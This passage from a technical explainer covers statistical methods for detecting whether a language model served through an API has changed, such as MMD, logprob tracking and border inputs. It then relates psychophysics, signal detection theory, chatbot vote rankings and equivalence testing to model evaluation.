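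Which differences the test can detect depends on how it measures similarity. If two answers count as similar only when both are correct, the MMD between A and C is zero. Counting only identical texts as similar would reveal any difference with enough samples, but a small sample of long texts contains hardly any identical pairs. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which two texts have the same token.

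This measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, so it can miss differences in how tokens are combined. Suppose one model writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability. Both words are equally common at both positions in both models, so the MMD is zero even though the models never write the same text.

Two samples from the same model will also differ a little, so the evaluator needs to know how large an MMD can arise by chance. To estimate this with a permutation test, the evaluator pools the texts from both models, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the MMD between the groups. The evaluator repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random splits whose MMD is at least as large as the MMD between the original samples.

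Suppose one model answers "Canberra" three times and the other answers "Sydney" three times. There are 20 ways to divide six answers into two labelled groups of three, and two of them separate the cities completely. The p-value is 2/20, or 10%, so three answers per model cannot give a significant result at the 5% level. With four answers per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

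Gao and colleagues tried this approach in 2024 on quantised and watermarked versions of five models. Watermarking slightly changes which words a model chooses so that the provider can recognise its texts. Each model continued 25 excerpts from Wikipedia for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten texts per excerpt, the test had a median power of 77.4%. Its power was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. The test also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after 42 training steps, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

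Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that served Llama models in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model served by one provider. They compared each endpoint with Meta's published weights in both 32-bit and 16-bit form, and counted it as deviating only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 deviated. On the Wikipedia prompts, one provider's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

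### Weak tests and false alarms

Later studies found the test less reliable. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues applied it to 8-bit versions of several models. For the smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would report a difference between identical models. Gao and colleagues' median also covered 4-bit versions and watermarks, which may partly explain the gap.

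Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers, programs that guess which model wrote a text, on 10,000 texts from an original model and 10,000 from its 8-bit version. On new texts the classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time. In earlier work on telling different models apart, classifiers of the same kind were right about 98% of the time. The near-chance results don't prove that the 8-bit versions are indistinguishable from the originals, because a better classifier might detect a difference. Even a judge who is right only 52% of the time does better than chance, and about 3,900 texts would be enough to show it.

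*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative for evaluators who can run the genuine model themselves. For each of 100 prompts, the evaluator collects one text from the API and 100 from the genuine model. Each text gets a score for how unusual its tokens are, based on where each token ranks by probability under the genuine model. If the API serves the same model, its text's score is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 genuine scores. Over many prompts, these positions should be spread evenly, and a standard statistical test measures whether they are.

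Zhu and colleagues compared this rank test with MMD, allowing each of them 100 texts from the API. They varied the share of the API's answers that came from a quantised model from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range:

| Quantised model | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
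| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would score 0.05 on identical models, so neither test is much use for detecting the 8-bit versions of Mistral and Gemma at this sample size.

MMD can also report a difference for trivial reasons. On one provider's version of Mistral, it reported a difference in every trial, while the rank test reported one in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a missing space at the start of each text. Their version of MMD compares texts character by character, so one missing space shifts every later character. When they put the space back, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

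Different serving software can have a similar effect. Cai and colleagues found that the MMD between two instances of the same model can be quite large when they run on different software, and they conclude that the test can't be fully trusted. Such a result is a false alarm if the test is meant to detect different weights, but it may be correct if the test is meant to detect different output distributions, as Gao and colleagues intended.

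### Reading the probabilities directly

If an API returns logprobs, an evaluator doesn't need to estimate probabilities by counting answers. In the example of 10% and 11%, the logprobs are −2.303 and −2.207, a difference of 0.095. Without noise, one request to each model would reveal this difference, but on real servers rounding makes logprobs vary slightly between identical requests.

Suppose this jitter has a standard deviation of 0.05, an assumed value. The evaluator then needs

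n = 2.487² × (0.05² + 0.05²)/0.095² ≈ 3.4,

or four requests to each model instead of 11,600. If the evaluator also has to estimate the jitter from the same requests, about five are enough. The inverse-square rule still applies, but it starts from a much lower number. To tell 10% from 10.1%, the evaluator would need about 1.1 million answers per model without logprobs, or about 310 requests with them.

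Chauvin and colleagues turned this into a method called logprob tracking. In their experiments they sent each model the prompt "x" ten times and requested only one token, along with the logprobs of the most probable tokens. They averaged each token's logprob over the ten requests to each model. The test statistic is the average gap between the two models' values:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |a_k − b_k|)/k,

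where a_i and b_i are the average logprobs of token i in the two models and k is the number of tokens. A permutation test then gives the p-value. APIs return only the 5 to 20 highest logprobs, so a token is sometimes missing from a reply. In that case they use the lowest logprob in that reply instead. For the toy models, S is 0.017 between A and D and 0.73 between A and C.

TinyChange is a benchmark of 290 altered versions of five open models, built to compare the method with others. The versions were made by removing weights, adding random noise to the weights, fine-tuning for 1 to 512 steps, or fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of extra numbers instead of all the weights.

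They summarise each test by its AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger test statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The costs below are for one test an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

| Test | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
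| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the two best tests overlap, so these totals don't establish that logprob tracking is better than the algebra questions across all the changes, or that the two are equally good. All the tests ran on the same altered models, so a paired comparison could be more precise than two separate intervals. Logprob tracking clearly costs less and is better at detecting very small changes, down to a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA changes were hard to detect with any of the tests. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

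Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. Nobody outside the providers knew when real changes had occurred, so the team used a strict rule to avoid false alarms. They counted a change only if S rose above 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. A switch from toy model A to toy model C, with an S of 0.73, would not have counted. This threshold was much higher than the one in the laboratory test, so the 37 cases are all large shifts.

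### Prompts on which two tokens are nearly tied

Chauvin and colleagues tried every endpoint they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, and only 23% returned logprobs. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which a tiny change in the model visibly changes the text. On these prompts, called border inputs, two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely next token.

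A model first gives each token a score and then converts the scores into probabilities. If only two tokens matter and the leading one is ahead by g, its probability at temperature T is

1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

Lowering the temperature has the same effect as enlarging the gap between the scores. Suppose fine-tuning increases the gap by 0.01. The leading token's probability then changes as follows:

| Temperature | Gap rises from 0 to 0.01 | Gap rises from 2 to 2.01 |
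|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 50.25% | 88.08% to 88.18% |
| 0.01 | 50% to 73% | stays at almost exactly 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% to 99.995% | stays at almost exactly 100% |

When the top tokens start out tied, an evaluator would need about 495,000 answers per model to detect the change at a temperature of 1, about 52 at 0.01, and only a handful at 0.001. If one token already has a clear lead, lowering the temperature makes the change harder to detect. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio grows without limit for almost any small change if the top tokens are tied, and falls to zero if they are not.

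Rounding makes some scores equal, though without it exact ties should almost never occur. The jitter on real servers can also change which of two nearly tied tokens comes first. An evaluator can therefore find border inputs by trial and error. Chauvin and colleagues send many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that give more than one answer. They sample each of these 50 times as a reference. To check for a change later, they send five of the prompts three times each and measure the total variation distance between the new answers and the reference. If a server always added its numbers in the same order, each prompt would give the same token every time and this search would probably find nothing.

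On an enlarged version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The next best method that uses only text reached 0.61 at the same cost. The method's AUC for detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87. It also found at least one border input for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints.

They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider Together AI had publicly explained one of these changes, announcing that requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model would go to a different model with 14 billion weights.

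### Detecting a change without knowing whether it matters

None of these methods shows what has changed. Logprob tracking reacts to new hardware and serving software as well as to new weights. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the names of the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in how the provider converts tokens into text. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

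A large distance doesn't imply a large loss of ability either. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with the difference in accuracy between pairs of endpoints and models on a set of programming tasks, and found the two only moderately related (R² = 0.392). One pair had a high MMD even though both versions solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. One version wrote code that didn't work, and the other wrote nonsense ending in rows of exclamation marks.

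The distance between two models' outputs also doesn't show which model is better. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reports that KL divergence, another common measure of the distance between two output distributions, indicated how often a quantised model disagreed with the original, but not whether the disagreements made it better or worse.

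Chauvin and colleagues therefore suggest using logprob tracking as a cheap alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. That investigation may still be inconclusive, because a benchmark is much less sensitive than the alarm. A single step of fine-tuning is enough to set off the alarm, but if that step lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points at a flip rate of 4%, a benchmark would need about 250,000 questions to detect the loss.

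## What do experiments on human perception show about detection thresholds?

Since the 1830s, psychologists have studied how small a difference people can notice between two weights, lights or sounds. Their field, psychophysics, relates physical quantities to what observers report about them. Its methods also apply when people or language models judge two outputs side by side.

### The just-noticeable difference

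Ernst Heinrich Weber, a German anatomist, had people compare lifted weights. The smallest increase they could notice, called the just-noticeable difference, was roughly a fixed fraction of the starting weight. If that fraction is 5%, a person needs an extra 5 grams to notice a change from 100 grams, and an extra 50 grams to notice a change from 1,000 grams.

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics with a book published in 1860, used this step as a unit for measuring sensation. He assumed that each just-noticeable difference adds the same amount to the sensation. If every step multiplies the weight by 1.05, doubling the weight takes about 14 steps, whether from 100 to 200 grams or from 1 to 2 kilograms. Under Fechner's assumption, sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the weight. Weber's rule holds fairly well for many senses but breaks down for very weak and very strong stimuli.

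To measure a just-noticeable difference, an experimenter presents the same two weights many times in random order, asks each time which is heavier, and repeats this with other pairs. People are right about half the time when the weights are almost equal, and nearly always right when the difference is large. The experimenter often sets the threshold at the difference where 75% of the answers are right, halfway between chance and perfect accuracy. Choosing 90% instead would give a larger threshold from the same answers.

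An older procedure asked observers to find the smallest difference they could notice. Cattell (1902) thought psychologists had used it ambiguously. Some observers chose a difference they seldom got wrong, which measures accuracy, while others tried to make several differences equally noticeable, which measures sensation.

### Peirce and Jastrow's experiment with weights

Many psychologists in the 1880s believed in a true threshold, a ratio below which nobody could tell two stimuli apart. Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow tested this belief on themselves in 1883–84. *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1885) contrasts two predictions. If a threshold exists, people should be wrong as often as right about any difference below it. If errors come only from random disturbances between the skin and the judgement, people should be right more often than wrong about every difference,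 however small, and the share of right answers should follow the normal curve.

They adapted a post-office scale so that a kilogram in its pan pressed on a fingertip with a quarter of its weight. In each trial an assistant either added a small weight and then removed it, or removed it and then put it back. The subject, who sat behind a screen, had to say which had happened. The small weights were 15, 30 and 60 grams, and later 5, 10 and 20 grams for Jastrow.

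A shuffled pack of 25 playing cards determined the order of the two changes, so the subject could not guess it by anticipating the operator's choices. This is an early use of randomisation in an experiment. Each two-hour sitting gave 150 trials per man, 50 with each weight.

The subject had to answer every time, and after each answer he rated his confidence from 0 to 3. A zero meant he had no preference, so that "it seemed nonsensical to answer at all".

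| Confidence | Peirce, 15 to 60 g | Jastrow, 15 to 60 g | Jastrow, 5 to 20 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 436 of 706 right (62%) | 783 of 1,123 (70%) | 1,038 of 1,560 (67%) |
| 1 | 231 of 282 (82%) | 497 of 594 (84%) | 99 of 115 (86%) |
| 2 | 92 of 102 (90%) | 184 of 196 (94%) | none |
| 3 | 34 of 35 (97%) | 60 of 62 (97%) | none |

The two men were right in two thirds of the 3,389 trials in which they reported zero confidence. If Peirce had been guessing at random, he would have had less than one chance in a billion of getting 436 or more of his 706 trials right.

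Peirce and Jastrow also found that the number of errors followed the normal curve as far down as they could trace it. They concluded that these results "destroy all presumption" in favour of a threshold. Their wording still allows for a threshold below the smallest weight they used, since no experiment can test every difference.

Peirce and Jastrow reported some flaws in the experiment. In the first two months, the operator took the weight off by pressing on the beam with a finger, which made the sensations less regular. Jastrow later got into the habit of counting the two kinds of change. Since each pack held 12 cards of one colour and 13 of the other, the count gave him a little information about what was still to come. They do not report this habit for Peirce, whose answers at zero confidence were also well above chance.

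### A curve without a cut-off

The psychometric function is the curve that relates the size of a difference to the share of correct answers. A simple model explains its shape by assuming that each weight produces an impression that varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal distribution. D-prime (d′) is the distance between the average impressions of the two weights, divided by the standard deviation of the impressions from a single weight, so it measures the difference in units of the observer's noise.

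An observer who has to name the heavier weight picks the one with the stronger impression. The gap between two impressions has a standard deviation of √2 in these units, so the probability of a right answer is

Φ(d′/√2).

The observer is right 92% of the time when d-prime is 2, 76% when it is 1, 64% when it is 0.5, and 52.8% when it is 0.1. The just-noticeable difference is usually set at 75% correct, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.95. For small values, accuracy exceeds guessing by about 0.28 times d-prime, so the inverse-square rule applies here too. Accuracy falls to 50% only when d-prime is zero.

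An online experiment tested this near the bottom of the curve. The 410 students judged which of two clouds contained more dots, with 56 trials each for the hardest comparison, 51 dots against 50. They were right on 51.3% of those trials, which is clearly above chance with nearly 23,000 answers. Half the students saw the two clouds one after the other and were right 52.0% of the time. The other half saw both clouds at once and were right 50.5% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. With 202 students in that group, the detection threshold was about 1.2 percentage points above chance, so people who see both clouds at once may still be able to make this distinction.

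### Sensitivity and criterion

Tests that let observers answer "no difference" are harder to interpret, because some people give that answer more readily than others. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed in the 1950s and 1960s, separates this readiness from the ability to perceive a difference.

Suppose an observer sees pairs that are either identical or slightly different. Each pair produces some amount of evidence for a difference, with a standard deviation of 1. Its average is 0 for identical pairs and d′ for different ones. The observer says "different" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed level, the criterion. If H is the share of different pairs that the observer calls different (hits), and F is the share of identical pairs that the observer calls different (false alarms), then

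d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2,

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The value c locates the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two averages, and a positive c means that the observer is reluctant to say "different".

Two observers with the same sensitivity, a d-prime of 0.5, can report differences at very different rates. If the first says "different" only when the evidence exceeds 1.5, this happens with 15.9% of the different pairs and 6.7% of the identical ones. If the second says it whenever the evidence exceeds 0, the rates are 69.1% and 50%. The first observer misses 84% of the differences and seems almost blind to them. But this observer still says "different" more than twice as often when there is a difference, and would choose correctly 64% of the time if asked to pick the stronger of two stimuli.

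Jastrow's confidence ratings show how easily a criterion moves. When he switched from weights of 15–60 grams to weights of 5–20 grams, his confidence fell sharply and he rated it zero for 93% of his answers, even though his accuracy for a given difference had improved with practice. He and Peirce thought this was because he no longer had the strong sensation of the 60-gram weight in memory for comparison. A user accustomed to large differences between chatbots may similarly report that two versions are alike, while still preferring one more often than chance.

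### What a tie option hides

Forced choice removes the observer's criterion for saying "different" by not allowing that answer. Sinauer's textbook *Sensation & Perception* gives the example of an observer who has to say whether three lines are actually misaligned, not just whether they look misaligned. If half the trials contain a misalignment, an observer who always says yes and one who always says no both score 50%, so readiness to say yes doesn't raise the score.

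If Peirce and Jastrow had allowed "no difference" as an answer, they would probably have recorded a tie wherever they rated their confidence as zero. More than half of each series of trials would then have been ties, and they would have lost more than 2,000 right answers.

Websites that rank chatbots by votes often let people declare a tie. Suppose one model's answers are better by a d-prime of 0.2. If voters have to choose, the better model wins 55.6% of the votes, and a two-sided test needs about 620 votes to detect the difference with 80% power. Now suppose voters declare a tie unless the gap between their two impressions exceeds 2 on the same scale. The better model then wins 10.2% of the votes and loses 6.0%, and 83.9% are ties. Comparing wins with losses now takes about 730 votes, including ties, to reach the same power. If voters require a gap of 3, ties rise to 96.4% and the number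 of votes needed rises to about 1,900. A tie option therefore reduces power somewhat, but treating ties as evidence that the models are equal is a more serious error.

### Why the same difference gives different success rates

Food scientists have compared many ways of asking people whether two samples differ. *Thurstonian scaling for sensory discrimination methods* (Bi and Kuesten, 2025) gives worked examples for several of them, all with a d-prime of about 1. The first four success rates below come from those examples, and the last is for an observer who uses the best possible rule. The final column gives the number of trials a one-sided test needs for 80% power.

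| Task | What the observer has to say | Success by guessing | Success at d′ ≈ 1 | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-alternative forced choice | Which of two samples is sweeter | 50% | 76% | 21 |
| Three-alternative forced choice | Which of three samples is sweetest | 33% | 64% | 15 |
| Duo-trio | Which of two samples matches a reference | 50% | 58% | 240 |
| Triangle | Which of three samples is the odd one out | 33% | 42% | 190 |
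| Same-different | Whether two samples are the same | 50% | 57% | 290 |

People who failed to find the odd sample out of three could often name the strongest of the same three samples. This is known as Gridgeman's paradox, after the statistician who discussed it in 1970, because the same people seemed both able and unable to tell the samples apart.

The Dutch sensory scientist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox by showing, according to an *Obituary* of him, that differences between the tasks explain the different numbers of right answers. Suppose two glasses hold the same drink and a third holds a slightly sweeter one. On one tasting, the identical drinks might rate 1 and 4 for sweetness and the sweeter one 5. A taster asked for the sweetest correctly picks 5, but one asked for the odd one out wrongly picks 1, because 4 and 5 are closer together. The same impressions lead to fewer right answers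 in the odd-one-out task. In an experiment with smells, both tasks gave almost the same d-prime even though their success rates differed.

In theory, d-prime does not depend on the task, so it can be used to compare results from different tests. The standards organisation ASTM lists tracking how far a product has moved from its reference samples, even when the test method changes, as one use of this scale.

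For very small differences, the choice of task matters far more than the table shows. In a task that names the quality to compare, accuracy exceeds chance by an amount proportional to d-prime. In the same-different task, the excess is proportional to the square of d-prime, because a small shift barely changes the distance between two noisy impressions. At a d-prime of 0.1, detecting a difference in sweetness takes about 1,900 trials if people name the sweeter of two samples, and about 2.4 million if they say whether the samples are the same.

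To use the efficient tasks to compare two versions of a model, an evaluator must know what to ask about, such as which answer is longer or more polite. An evaluator who doesn't know what an update changed can only ask whether the outputs differ or which answer is better, and the update may not have changed the quality of the answers.

### From single comparisons to chatbot rankings

In 1927 the American psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone extended this reasoning to qualities that have no physical scale, such as the quality of handwriting or the severity of an opinion. His law of comparative judgement gives every item an average impression s, around which individual impressions vary with standard deviation σ. The probability that people prefer A to B is

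Φ((s_A − s_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)),

where r is the correlation between the two impressions. If all items have the same σ and the correlation is zero, this becomes the forced-choice formula Φ(d′/√2). An evaluator can then work backwards from the votes to the distance between the items.

The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 does the same with a slightly different curve. It gives each item a rating β, and the probability that A beats B is

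1/(1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B))).

When suitably scaled, the two curves differ by at most about one percentage point. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to their own prompt, uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a ranking. The model can place two chatbots on the same scale even if few people have compared them directly, because it also uses their results against other chatbots.

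Suppose an updated model wins 52% of its votes against the previous version. The position on the normal curve that corresponds to 52% is 0.050, so d-prime is 0.050 × √2, or about 0.07. One vote has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, and a two-sided test with 80% power needs the lead of 2 points to be 2.80 standard errors. The number of votes must therefore be

(2.80 × 50/2)² = 4,900.

| Win rate | d′ | Gap in rating points (400-point scale, as in chess) | Independent votes needed |
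|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 70 | 196 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 35 | 784 |
| 52% | 0.07 | 14 | 4,900 |
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | 19,600 |

These figures assume that the votes are independent. If each person casts ten votes and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the number of votes required nearly doubles, from 4,900 to about 9,300.

### How sensitive are human judges in practice?

There is little direct evidence on how well people notice small differences between versions of the same chatbot. The closest large body of data comes from machine translation. Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022), in *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, analysed 4,004 comparisons between translation systems, which Microsoft had collected over two years. For each comparison, people rated about 600 translations from each system from 0 to 100.

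Wei and colleagues looked for the difference in average rating above which at least 95% of comparisons were statistically significant. For English to German, this level was 3.5 points, while the median difference between systems was only 0.7. For English to French, the level was 3.8 and the median difference was 1.2. Of the ten language pairs with the most comparisons, only Japanese to English had a median difference above this level. The 95% requirement is somewhat stricter than the 80% required for the detection thresholds used here, but that doesn't explain such a wide gap.

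Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many ratings to reliably get significant results in half of the past comparisons. Statistical methods for reducing noise typically help only about as much as collecting 20% more ratings. Wei and colleagues recommend stopping early when a difference is obvious and spending the money on close cases. At three times the existing budget, this made the ratings up to 27% more efficient. The number of interim checks has to be fixed in advance, because stopping as soon as a result looks significant produces extra false alarms.

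### When the judge misses information that is in the text

When a judge does poorly at telling two sets of outputs apart, the outputs may be nearly alike or the judge may be overlooking the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, separated these explanations in a forced-choice test of AI against human answers. The answers came from a psychological test in which people explain why characters in short stories lie, joke or misunderstand each other. The researchers used only answers that count as correct under the psychological test's scoring rules.

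Each of 3,824 people saw one story with two answers to the same question, one written by a person and one by a GPT model. Half had to pick out the AI's answer, and the other half the person's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 did the same task with their own answers. Across the trials, each pair of answers appeared in both orders. The table gives the average d-prime.

| AI answers written by | Judge | Asked to find the AI answer | Asked to find the human answer |
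|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | People | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | People | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues did not apply the usual division by √2 for a choice between two options, so their values are larger than they would be on the scale used above. A value of 0.27 means that people identified the human answer only about 55% of the time. People judged each pair four times in each order, so with a standard correction for perfect scores, no pair can exceed 2.56. GPT-5's value was close to this maximum.

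People found GPT-5's answers harder to recognise than GPT-4's, although most of the information distinguishing them from human answers was still there. A simple statistical model using 12 features, including length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the source of 98.3% of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5% of the GPT-5 pairs. People relied on length, which worked for GPT-4 because its answers were noticeably longer. They still relied on length for GPT-5, whose answers were not, and made little use of punctuation and typing errors. People who used chatbots more often were better at recognising GPT-5's answers, but not at recognising human ones.

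A judge who perceives no difference scores around zero, but GPT-4 scored −1.11, which means it chose wrongly far more often than chance. It picked longer answers both when asked to find the AI and when asked to find the human. An evaluator could have improved GPT-4's results by reversing its answers when it was asked to find the human.

GPT-4 also tended to choose whichever answer came first, with a criterion of −0.72 when looking for the AI. Collecting more votes doesn't remove this bias. Showing each pair in both orders stops the bias from favouring either model, but a judge that mostly responds to position will still have little sensitivity. The 4,900 votes in the example would also have to come from many different prompts, because a model's repeated votes on one pair are not independent.

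GPT-5 judged only its own answers against human ones, for eight stories, and those answers differ much more than answers from two versions of one model. Its success therefore does not show that it would notice a small update to another model.

### Models as observers

Signal detection theory can also describe how a model makes decisions. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied it to when a model should use a tool. They wrote 1,880 questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one, and asked 44 open models to answer them. A fixed rule scored how much each action would help, from −3 to 3. The study measured a model's sensitivity by how steeply its share of yes answers rose with this score, and its criterion as the score at which a fitted curve reached 50% yes.

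Two models had almost the same balanced accuracy on an existing benchmark of tool use, 0.65 and 0.64, but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, and the other used it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have. Of two releases of Mistral Small with 24 billion weights, the earlier had a criterion of +2.18, which makes it reluctant to act, and the later had a criterion of −1.10, which makes it eager. Dong and colleagues advise reading only the sign and rank of these values, since some models' rate of yes answers never reaches 50% within the range of the questions. The criterion on these questions also did not consistently predict the criterion on other benchmarks.

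Adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activations altered the criterion. One Mistral model with 24 billion weights used a tool in 37% of 600 test cases before the change and 55% after it, while its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. An accuracy test with a detection threshold of five points would probably have missed this change, which affected nearly one decision in five.

In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether temperature moves only the criterion, using three small models, 8,000 factual questions and seven temperatures, for 168,000 answers in all. He used the average logprob of each answer as the evidence that it was correct. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2 moved the criterion, but it also made the evidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This was not because the models had become more knowledgeable, as one model's accuracy fell from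 59.2% to 33.6%. In a perception experiment the stimulus stays the same when the observer becomes more cautious, but here the temperature changed the answers being judged.

### Where votes differ from perception experiments

Peirce felt the same few weights on the same finger hundreds of times, and the weights differed in only one way. Votes on chatbots come from different people asking about different things, and the models can differ in many ways at once. A d-prime computed from votes therefore doesn't measure how well anyone can tell the models apart.

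Suppose an update makes a model's answers much shorter. Every voter can tell the two versions apart every time, but half prefer the new version and half prefer the old one. The win rate is then 50% and the d-prime is zero. The formula treats the variation in votes as noise within one observer, but here it comes from a stable disagreement between people. An evaluator could discover this by asking the same people to vote repeatedly on new prompts, since each would keep choosing the same version.

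Preferences on different kinds of prompt can cancel out in the same way. If the new version wins 70% of the votes on programming questions and 30% on letters, and the two kinds of prompt are equally common, it wins 50% overall. If programming questions later make up 60% of the prompts, the win rate rises to 54% without any change in either model. A just-noticeable difference for weight describes an observer's sensitivity to a physical quantity, but a win rate also depends on who votes and what they ask.

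Voters could be asked to match an answer to a reference text from one of the two models, as in the duo-trio test. This would measure whether they can tell the models apart, whichever model they prefer. However, it needs far more trials, and voters would have to notice a model's style across answers to different prompts, which is harder than recognising the taste of a drink.

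## What must be shown before two models may be called equivalent?

A developer who has compressed a model usually hopes to find no significant difference from the original. That result is easy to get, because a small enough test misses almost any difference.

### Passing by testing less

Suppose compression flips 12% of a model's answers between right and wrong, the median in Singh's collection. The developer runs a one-sided test and calls the two models equivalent if it finds no significant drop. The power formula for detecting a difference gives the chance that the compressed model passes:

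| Questions | Chance of passing after a true drop of 2 points | After a true drop of 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 43% | 91% |
| 10,000 | below 0.01% | 78% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 14% |

The rule favours developers who test with fewer questions. A model that has lost two points passes a 100-question test six times out of seven, while a model that has lost only 0.3 points usually fails a 100,000-question test, even if the loss is too small for anyone to mind.

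Drug makers faced the same problem when they had to show that a new formulation delivers as much of a drug to the bloodstream as the old one. According to *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987), statisticians at the time usually declared two formulations equivalent if an ordinary test found no significant difference at the 5% level and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect an important difference.

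The power requirement rules out tiny tests, but the method still accepts a narrower range of differences as the test grows. For an important difference of two points and a flip rate of 12%, it requires about 2,350 questions and accepts any measured difference up to 1.4 points. Two models that truly differ by two points would pass 20% of the time. With four times as many questions, the method accepts measured differences only up to 0.7 points. A measured difference of one point would therefore pass in the smaller test and fail in the larger one, although the larger test gives better evidence that the true difference is below two points.

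### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann compared this practice with the two one-sided tests procedure, or TOST, which later became the accepted method for such drug comparisons. The tester first declares an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that counts as unimportant. If Δ is the true difference in accuracy between the altered model and the original, the hypotheses are

null hypothesis: Δ ≤ −m or Δ ≥ m

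alternative: −m < Δ < m.

TOST (two one-sided tests) assumes that the models differ by at least the margin until the results show otherwise, whereas an ordinary test assumes that they are equal. A tester with too little data therefore cannot use TOST to declare them equivalent.

Let D be the measured difference and SE its standard error, which for a paired comparison on N questions with flip rate f is √(f/N). The tester declares equivalence only if both of these hold:

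(D + m)/SE > 1.645 and (D − m)/SE < −1.645.

If the first holds, the altered model scores significantly higher than m points below the original, and if the second holds, it scores significantly lower than m points above the original. *Equivalence Tests*, a primer on the method, gives the formulas for two separate samples, which differ only in the standard error.

If two models truly differ by at least the margin, the chance of calling them equivalent is at most 5%, even though the tester runs two tests. Both conditions must hold, and if the altered model is truly m points worse, the first holds only 5% of the time.

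A simpler way to apply the same rule is to compute the interval from D − 1.645·SE to D + 1.645·SE and declare equivalence if all of it lies between −m and m. This is a 90% confidence interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end. With a margin of two points, a flip rate of 12% and fewer than about 810 questions, the interval is too wide to fit between −m and m, even if the two scores are identical.

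An ordinary test for a difference and a test for equivalence can give four combinations of results. The table shows one example of each, for a margin of two points. The first three come from the compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B that Kübler and colleagues tested on 25,282 questions. The last treats Singh's average results for two compressed versions of Qwen2.5 7B as if they came from a single run of 1,000 questions. The final column gives the number of Singh's 1,707 published comparisons with each combination.

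| Comparison | Measured change | 90% interval | Difference detected | Equivalence shown | Singh's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, weights and activations as 8-bit integers | −0.02 | −0.30 to +0.26 | no | yes | 110 |
| Llama, 8-bit cache and attention | −0.79 | −1.10 to −0.48 | yes | yes | 11 |
| Llama, 4-bit weights | −1.73 | −2.10 to −1.36 | yes | no | 379 |
| Qwen, AWQ against GPTQ | −0.58 | −2.77 to +1.61 | no | no | 1,207 |

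The version of Llama with the 8-bit cache is worse than the original, but by less than two points. The two versions of Qwen have closer scores, but the test was too small to show either that they differ or that they are equivalent. About 71% of the published comparisons are inconclusive in the same way. Among newer compressed models, 17% were shown to be equivalent, compared with 5% of older ones, but more than three quarters of the newer comparisons are still inconclusive.

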